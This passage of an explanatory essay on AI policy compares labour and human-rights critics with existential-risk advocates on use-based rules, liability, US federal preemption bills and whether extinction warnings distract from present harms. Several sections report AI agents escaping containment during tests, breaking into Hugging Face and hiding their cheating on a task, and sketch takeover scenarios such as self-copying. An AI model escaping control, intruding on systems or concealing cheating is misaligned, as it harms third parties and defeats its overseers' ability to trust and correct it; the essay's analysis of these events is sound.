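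None of the four groups appears to have campaigned against impact assessments, bargaining or bans on particular uses. SB 947's registered opponents were mostly business associations and companies such as Uber and Lyft, along with hospitals, counties and cities, which are also large employers.

### Whether rules on use come too late

Existential-risk advocates mainly object that such rules apply too late. A law on hiring software applies once someone uses the software to screen applicants. A very capable model might cause harm earlier if it escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did, helped its developer build something more dangerous, or was copied by a thief.

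The EU's AI Act exempts research, development and testing before a system goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Even the new ban on sexual images applies to a developer only when it brings a system to market or into use, so companies may still develop the ability to make such images.

The critics asked for more than the EU enacted, so a fair test should use their full list. Suppose a company is training a large model that it does not plan to release for a year. Its engineers already use an early version to write code for the next model. If every demand became law, the company would face these changes before release:

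| Demand | What would change before release |
|---|---|
| Bans on surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition | Nothing, unless the company used the model on its own staff in a banned way |
| Impact assessment during development | A published study of who could be harmed, with affected people taking part |
| Explanation and human review | Nothing, unless the model helped decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss |
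| Bargaining before new technology | Negotiations before engineers used the model in their work, if they had a union |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees could report harm or misuse without losing their jobs |
| Consent and payment for creative work | Fewer works to train on, or higher costs |
| Protection for data workers | Better conditions for the people who rate the model's answers |

The impact assessment would come closest to what existential-risk advocates want. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) confirms that the 150 organisations asked for assessments "during the development" as well as before deployment. The right to life is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so an assessor could ask whether the model might help someone make a pathogen. But the demand would not require tests for hacking, deception or escape.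 An assessor who started from intended uses could study bias in hiring carefully and still miss that the model was learning to break into other companies' computers.

Bargaining could matter more than its place on a union's list suggests. A company that gives its engineers an AI agent is introducing technology at work, so the engineers could refuse to agree until the company had tested the agent and given them the power to shut it down. But most engineers at the leading AI companies have no union, and those who hold valuable shares may not want to slow the work. Whistleblower protection would help even without a union. Several employees have publicly criticised their companies' plans, and others would probably do so if they could not be dismissed for it.

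The objection holds against the critics' list as it stands, because a company could pay its artists and data workers, publish an assessment, negotiate with its engineers and still finish training a model that nobody could control.

This argument fails against some rules based on use, because a legislature can also regulate what a company does with a model internally. In November 2026, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would prohibit using AI to build more powerful AI. Such a rule could apply to a company's engineers months before a model's release. Enforcing it would require inspections inside the company, unlike enforcing existing rules on hiring software.

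### Who decides and who bears the harm

Critics can make the same charge of lateness against rules on unreleased frontier models, which would have come too late for the Dutch parents and Williams, or would never have covered the software that harmed them. The parents lost their benefits before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Detroit's police arrested Williams more than three years before OpenAI released GPT-4.

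Critics also ask who takes part in testing before a release. Usually it is the developer, outside evaluators and perhaps government officials, none of whom is likely to have been subject to decisions made with a benefits office's software. The AFL-CIO wants ordinary people to shape "how, when and if" anyone deploys new technology, and the "if" would let them reject it. Involving them could also help find faults. If Pillion and her colleagues had tried the empathy software before their employer adopted it, someone could have pointed out that it might give a hoarse voice a lower score.

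Harm also falls unevenly, often on people with little power to object. European law protects office workers from emotion-reading software, but not asylum seekers. A test for catastrophic capabilities would not flag that software, because its danger comes from the authority border guards give it.

This reply justifies rules on AI use in their own right, but it does not show that they would contain a model that escapes its developer. Human review can stop a system from misusing authority that an employer or police force has given it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting without authority from anyone.

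The critics' principle that people who would bear a harm should have a say in whether to risk it may also support the advocates. Under that principle, a company training a model that could kill everyone would need the consent of far more people than its staff and customers. The 2025 superintelligence statement's condition of strong public support partly reflects this requirement.

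## Liability for harm and federal override of state law

Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay the person who suffered it. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care, even if no regulator has written a rule for its product. Existential-risk advocates and labour and human-rights critics both want AI companies to be liable for more of the harm they cause. In the United States, most liability law is state law, and so are most laws written specifically for AI. Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt, or override, some of those AI laws.

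### One injury under three rules

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, and a second firm adapts it into an assistant that answers customers' questions for a pharmacy chain. The assistant tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a heart drug. The patient survives, but the injuries cost $600,000 in treatment and lost wages.

Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, the patient has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. If the second firm never tested the assistant on doses, it will probably lose. If the developer tested the model thoroughly and could not have foreseen the flaw, it will probably owe nothing. If both companies were careful, the patient bears the whole loss.

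Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the patient does not have to find out what the developer's engineers knew or which tests they skipped. The patient must still prove that the model caused the injury, which could be difficult if the second firm changed the model and nobody kept a record of the conversation.

Joint and several liability determines from whom the patient can collect when more than one company is responsible, and it can accompany either of the other rules. Say a court assigns 70% of the responsibility for $600,000 in damages to the second firm and 30% to the developer, and the firm has only $50,000 left. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would get $50,000 from the firm and $180,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full $600,000 from either company,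 and so can collect the firm's $50,000 and the remaining $550,000 from the developer. The developer can then try to recover the firm's share, but the firm has nothing left.

### What each group asks of liability law

In its April 2023 policy brief, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked governments to make developers of general-purpose AI, and of systems likely to perform critical functions, strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. Developers would also be jointly and severally liable with the firms that deploy their models, if the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment.

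FLI argued that developers often do not understand how their systems behave, that the systems can change after sale, and that customers use them in unforeseen ways. This makes negligence hard to prove, because a company is usually negligent only if it could have foreseen the harm. However, FLI also described liability as a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which fits a fault-based rule rather than strict liability, under which a developer pays however diligent it was.

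The authorisation condition would matter most for open-weight models. In the pharmacy example, the developer sold access to the second firm, so it clearly authorised the product. If the firm had instead downloaded the model under a licence that allowed commercial use, a court would have to decide whether publishing the model counted as implicit authorisation. If so, anyone who released a capable model to the public could owe damages for products they did not know about.

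Labour and human-rights critics have put more emphasis on enforcing existing laws. The first principle in AI Now's *Zero Trust AI Governance* is to enforce them vigorously, and Gebru complained in October 2026 that companies want to avoid liability under them. Consumer law prohibits false claims about a product, labour law covers pay and dismissal, and product law covers dangerous defects. In April 2023 the heads of four federal agencies, including the consumer and employment regulators, announced that they would apply existing law to automated systems.

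The applicant who cared for her father might benefit most from civil-rights law. An employer can sometimes be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes women, even unintentionally, unless it can justify the method. The company that sold the software may be liable too. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination after more than 100 employers had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

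Federal enforcement also changes with the administration. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination of this kind. Applicants can still sue, but those who can't afford to now depend more on state officials and state civil-rights law. Critics therefore have a strong interest in preserving state law.

The two groups agree that a developer should not be able to pass all its responsibility to its customers. FLI wanted liability to reach developers as well as the firms that deploy their models, and AI Now and its co-authors argued against letting developers escape their duties with a disclaimer. FLI's rule would make it easier for the pharmacy patient to sue the developer, while enforcing civil-rights law would help the job applicant more. The European Union's revised product-liability directive, which applies to products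 sold from 9 December 2026, covers the patient's injuries but not discrimination in hiring. It treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault, although the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective.

### Why liability is a weak deterrent for catastrophe

Liability gives a company no financial reason to avoid damage beyond what it could pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $5 billion because it cannot pay more than it has. Liability alone would give it no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 billion in expected damage.

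The expected liability payment for human extinction is zero, because no claimant, court or company would remain. Executives would still have a reason for caution in their own survival, but they have that reason without any liability law, and it does not help if they underestimate the danger.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case he had in mind. But the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, OpenAI would probably have to pay less than $20 million in punitive damages, which is very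 little for a company of its size. Weil also suggested compulsory insurance. Insurers would charge careless developers more before anything went wrong, but no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. But the framework it examined states this only as a principle, so somebody would still have to write a standard that a court could apply.

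Liability works better for the harms the critics describe, because those harms are more common and usually leave someone who can sue. The main obstacle is cost. An applicant who has lost one job opportunity cannot easily pay an expert to examine the software, so she may need a group lawsuit like Mobley's or help from a state attorney general.

### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets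 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws are weak. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a vague plan, and gives xAI's "barebones" document as an example. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The auditors must follow accepted standards, but the law gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. SB 53 also does nothing to compensate victims, because only California's attorney general can sue for its penalties.

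Other state laws, such as California's SB 947 on dismissals and AB 2013 on training data, are closer to the critics' concerns. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI in 2024, but in 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a milder one, SB 189. Texas prohibits developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. General laws on discrimination, employment and consumer protection also apply, whether or not a company uses AI.

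### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The bill exempted general laws that treated AI the same as anything else. Bullock said the moratorium would have replaced the suspended laws with "essentially nothing".

Both groups opposed the moratorium. Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, testified against it to a House subcommittee that month, and Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, urged senators to reject it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group concerned with AI safety, also campaigned against it. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt in the *New York Times*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer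 Protections for Three Years* (2026). A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by issuing an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a rights group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. An executive order on its own does not override state law, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress. The administration can still sue states or withhold grants, but reliably suspending their laws would require an act of Congress.

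### The bargain in the Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would set national safety rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors' reasons include the need for greater uniformity.

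The national rules would have been stronger than the state laws in several ways. Licensed auditors would have checked whether large developers were reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, and fines could have reached $1 million a day. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, which was receiving $15 million. State attorneys general could have seen confidential reports and helped enforce the federal rules. Bullock thought the most important gain was the Commerce Department's power to set minimum standards for developers' plans and auditors, because no state has comparable expertise.

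The draft contained less for workers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, employers would have had to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. Most of the other measures on work were forecasts, studies and training programmes. None would have required an employer to negotiate before introducing AI.

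The draft would have preserved ordinary claims for negligence and defective products, so the pharmacy patient could still have sued the developer. But it would have given licensed auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, even if they had approved those models carelessly. CAISI could have revoked an auditor's licence, which might have kept auditors careful if the agency used that power.

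Safety groups objected to the override within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling", which states could not exceed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that it "does not justify preempting" the states' own safeguards. He thought state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more than the draft.

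Tech Times also reported that unions and consumer advocates almost universally rejected the draft. A month earlier, the AFL-CIO and other unions had asked Congress for a minimum standard that states could exceed, in the letter that FLI later signed. The draft would instead stop states from exceeding federal rules on developing models. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* quoted the consumer group Public Citizen calling the draft a "disastrous proposal". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's state also opposed it.

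### Which state laws the draft would have suspended

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt AB 2013, along with part of another California law that requires large AI companies to watermark synthetic images, sound and video. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Either way, the states would have lost their own rules, but the frontier laws would have had a federal replacement. AB 2013 would have had no real replacement, because the draft did not require its reports for frontier models to describe the training data. Voluntary standards would have replaced the watermarking rule.

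The office also said that state laws on the use and deployment of AI would survive, along with general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy. The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister agreed that the override was narrow and temporary, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). That is true compared with the 2025 moratorium, but Bullock argues that courts would probably have applied it to more laws than the sponsors named.

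The draft would have preempted laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model. No earlier preemption law uses that phrase, so no precedent settles its meaning. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If a company could comply with a state law on selling AI only by retraining its model, a court might similarly treat that law as regulating development.

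Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have preempted AB 2013, the Texas law, Colorado's SB 189 and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. It was uncertain whether laws to protect children from chatbots would have survived, since some companies might have had to retrain their models to comply. SB 947 would very probably have survived, because an employer can have a person review a dismissal without changing the software. The job applicant could still have sued for discrimination, but a new state law requiring vendors to test models for bias during training would have been vulnerable to preemption.

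A state law adopting FLI's 2023 proposal might also have been at risk of federal override. Strict liability for AI developers would apply only after someone was harmed, which suggests regulation of deployment. But it would single out developers and be meant to change how they build models, so they could have argued that it regulated development. The exemption for common-law claims would not clearly have protected a new statute.

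### The narrower FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower override. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The bill expressly preserved general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for organisations that use AI. AB 2013 would probably have survived too, because it deals with training data, not catastrophic risk.

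According to the summary, the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could suggest that existing state laws were unaffected. The bill also omitted the draft's protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's own protection would probably have stayed in force, since whistleblowing is not among the three subjects closed to the states.

In exchange, the Commerce Secretary would have gained the power to stop the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary again found a danger. No state law gives an official comparable power over an unreleased model. The bill's strictest tier covered developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI. A company that invested heavily but had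 little revenue could have avoided both that tier and the one below it.

Several safety groups that had disliked the draft welcomed the bill, according to statements collected in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said that important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, companies might have had no detailed rules to follow while officials wrote the federal ones.

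Neither AI Now nor any union was among the supporters in that collection. Since Trahan's office selected the statements to promote the bill, their absence does not show that they opposed it. But AI Now objected to the permitting law in November, saying it would override local authority over technology companies, which suggests that it remains suspicious of such trades. Opposition to preemption had also become an election issue. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares preemption to the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, which many workers blame for factory closures. Perriello, a candidate for Congress, wrote that voters had asked about AI at every event in the campaign's first week.

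Trahan had revised the bill again by December, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws. The table compares how each version would have affected the main kinds of state law. The entries for the moratorium include laws passed later, as if they had already existed.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill | Revised bill, December 2026 |
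|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Suspended | Suspended, with federal replacements | Mostly suspended, with federal replacements | Kept where stronger |
| AB 2013 on training data | Suspended | Suspended | Probably kept | Kept |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Suspended | Almost certainly suspended, in Bullock's view | Probably kept | Kept |
| SB 947 on dismissals | Suspended | Very probably kept | Kept | Kept |
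| General civil-rights, labour and product law | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### Whether the groups' interests diverged

Both groups stood to lose from the moratorium, which would have blocked new state laws on frontier models and on hiring without giving either group anything in exchange. Their joint opposition is therefore weak evidence about whether either would give up the other's laws if offered enough in return.

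Under the June draft, existential-risk advocates would have given up three weak state laws for a stronger federal one, while the critics would have lost AB 2013 and perhaps Colorado's law for little more than layoff notices and studies. On existing laws alone, their interests diverged. Safety groups still opposed the draft. Bullock's main objection was that it would have blocked stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and its risks harder to deny. Labour and human-rights critics have the same interest in future state laws, because states have acted on AI at work while Congress has not.

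According to Bullock, an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would probably have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. The July bill came close to that, and the response from several safety groups suggests Bullock was right. The bill would have left in place almost all the laws the critics care about most, so they and the safety groups differed on it mainly in their priorities. Unions had supported a frontier bill in California, but they had much more at stake in rules on dismissal and discrimination.

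Existential-risk advocates and labour critics could still conflict if Congress offered strict controls on frontier models in return for a broad override of state law. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years might accept that trade, because they would value a federal power to stop a dangerous model more than any state law on hiring. A union would have good reason to refuse, since its members could spend those years without new protection from software used to schedule or dismiss them. Senate negotiators were considering such a trade in September.

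The December bills avoid this conflict by letting states go further, but they also give up the preemption that the industry and many Republicans wanted in return. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. If a bill without it cannot attract enough Republican votes, its sponsors will have to decide whether to restore some of it.

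## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms

Labour and human-rights critics often say that warnings of extinction harm their cause even when no bill makes legislators choose between the two. Their distraction argument has four premises:

- Legislators, researchers, funders and the public have limited attention, time and money for AI.
- Warnings of extinction take up a share of these.
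- Without the warnings, that share would go to present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of data workers.
- AI companies gain from the warnings.

Warnings of extinction could distract people from present harms even if no company profited from the warnings. Critics bring up profit because it would explain why people who build AI keep saying it might kill everyone.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms was already common in 2023. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also complained that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American the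 same year, accused "AI doomers" of using "junk science" to focus the world's attention on a fantasy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* said extinction talk could distract several groups, including regulators, the public and AI researchers. The evidence for such distraction varies widely between these groups.

### Criti-hype

Critics often call extinction warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). For example, a campaigner might warn that a hiring program can read applicants' personalities from their faces. If it can't, the campaigner has repeated the vendor's sales pitch, and an employer who hears the warning may want to buy the program.

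Bender and Hanna, a sociologist, argued this at length in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, they divide believers in AI into boosters, who expect a utopia, and doomers, who expect collapse and extinction. Bender and Hanna think both groups vastly overrate the same product. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

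In her October interview with Democracy Now!, Timnit Gebru alleged regulatory capture and called claims of existential risk overblown. A month later, Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* about whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now is more open to work on safety, since she objects only to the claims about extinction.

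### The dispute on the left in autumn 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's interest in extinction risk divided people who agreed with him on most other issues. By early May 2026 he had hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, treated the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism".

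The dispute grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within about a week of the Sanders-Casar bill's announcement and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an argument among specialists had suddenly reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

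The British socialist writer Richard Seymour responded in Jacobin that a large language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. In his view, when researchers say its goal is to reduce prediction errors, they are only describing what its designers built it to do. He argued that extinction scenarios treat this description as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

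OpenAI's agents complicate this argument. Nobody told them to break into Hugging Face or to hide their cheating, yet they did both in pursuit of the task their developers had set. It would make little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents' goals were real in Seymour's sense. But breaking into a company to cheat on a test is far short of what Seymour said a lethal system might have to do, such as copying itself to other computers, taking control of weapons laboratories and hiring people to help.

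Writing from the left, Phillips (2026) replied to Seymour and other sceptics in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. Phillips conceded that earlier panics about nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider had come to nothing, and that Silicon Valley had oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but argued that a real danger can follow false alarms, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips added that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had escaped containment during tests.

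### False, exaggerated for profit, or less urgent

On social media, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game, but in his article he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. Being sincere or having something to sell doesn't determine whether a person is right, so whether the risk exists and whether companies exploit it are separate questions.

The claim that the extinction risk is false is about what AI systems can do and how they behave, while a narrower version is only about the date. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030, but accepted that AI carries many real risks and is already causing harm. He also thought constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Someone who agrees with Marcus could still support strict rules on frontier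 models, because a model that attacks banks or hospitals is dangerous even if it doesn't threaten human survival.

The claim that people exaggerate the risk of extinction for profit concerns their motives, and the risk may be real even if the claim is true. The possibility of such a motive is a reason to give more weight to the views of people with no stake in AI companies.

One can also accept the risk as real and still give it lower priority. The essay in Noema comes close to this view by arguing that work on present problems could also reduce longer-term existential risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to the editorial in Nature, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Low probability alone is a poor reason to ignore extinction, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people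 amounts to eight million expected deaths.

However, as with a pause, priorities also depend on how much a measure would lower the risk. Critics who give extinction a lower priority therefore need to show that the proposed measures would do little to lower it, or that its probability is far below one in a thousand.

### Whether companies gain

Seymour notes that fear of extinction was part of the justification for starting OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. In his summary, the reasoning was that if conscientious people did not build the technology, worse people would. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people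 to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich.

Phillips replied that many people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, officials and whistleblowers. Some examples support this better than others. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has no AI product to sell, but his warning was about banking infrastructure, not extinction. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors, have endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company and said the warnings were "not a marketing stunt".

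A company's gain from a warning also depends on what follows it. A chief executive who says that AI could be enormously dangerous, and then raises money to build it carefully, may well profit, but a company does not profit from a campaign that ends in the Sanders-Casar bill, under which its managers could go to prison. The critics' premise is therefore convincing when applied to executives who warn but propose no binding rule, and weak when applied to groups such as ControlAI that want to outlaw the product.

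### Experiments on public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only convenient results.

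One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

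The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

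| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

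Only one of the seven results suggests that such warnings distract people from present harms. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. A rough calculation from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that the true effect was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large loss of concern is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

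In June, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

These ratings do not test whether attention is limited, because a participant can give a nine to both unfair hiring and extinction. Legislators and newspaper editors often have to choose between such issues. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

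September 2026 was a cruder but much larger test. Extinction briefly dominated public discussion of AI, yet on 30 September California's governor signed a law on the dismissal of workers by software, and in November voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot. These results show that efforts to address present harms can advance in the same season as concern about extinction. They don't show what would have happened without Coxon's post, because unions and residents had already been campaigning for months.

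Existential-risk advocates have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants messages that build public support for AI governance, so they have little reason to understate the appeal of extinction warnings.

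### How separate the two research fields are

If extinction research took people away from work on present harms, the shift might be visible in the academic literature. Two recent studies have mapped that literature. They use "AI safety" for research on the control and reliability of AI, including catastrophic risk, and "AI ethics" for research on fairness, accountability and social harm.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords and traced who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random.

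Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But they lay on 52.9% even when the field labels were random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. And 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Many researchers may therefore know both subjects even if they rarely write with people from the other field.

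Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model score 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers on how far each one engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, though only 1.48% of them did so.

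The exact figures depend on difficult judgments. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample of the papers, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement figure is not a fully independent check. Still, scoring errors are unlikely to overturn a result as lopsided as 95.4%.

Safety research can be separate from ethics research without drawing attention away from it. A mathematician who studies how to keep an AI agent from resisting shutdown might otherwise have studied another branch of computer science, not the pay of data workers. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so neither field appears to be crowding out the other. But their sample included two conferences devoted largely to ethics, and nobody knows how many ethics papers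 there would have been without the extinction debate.

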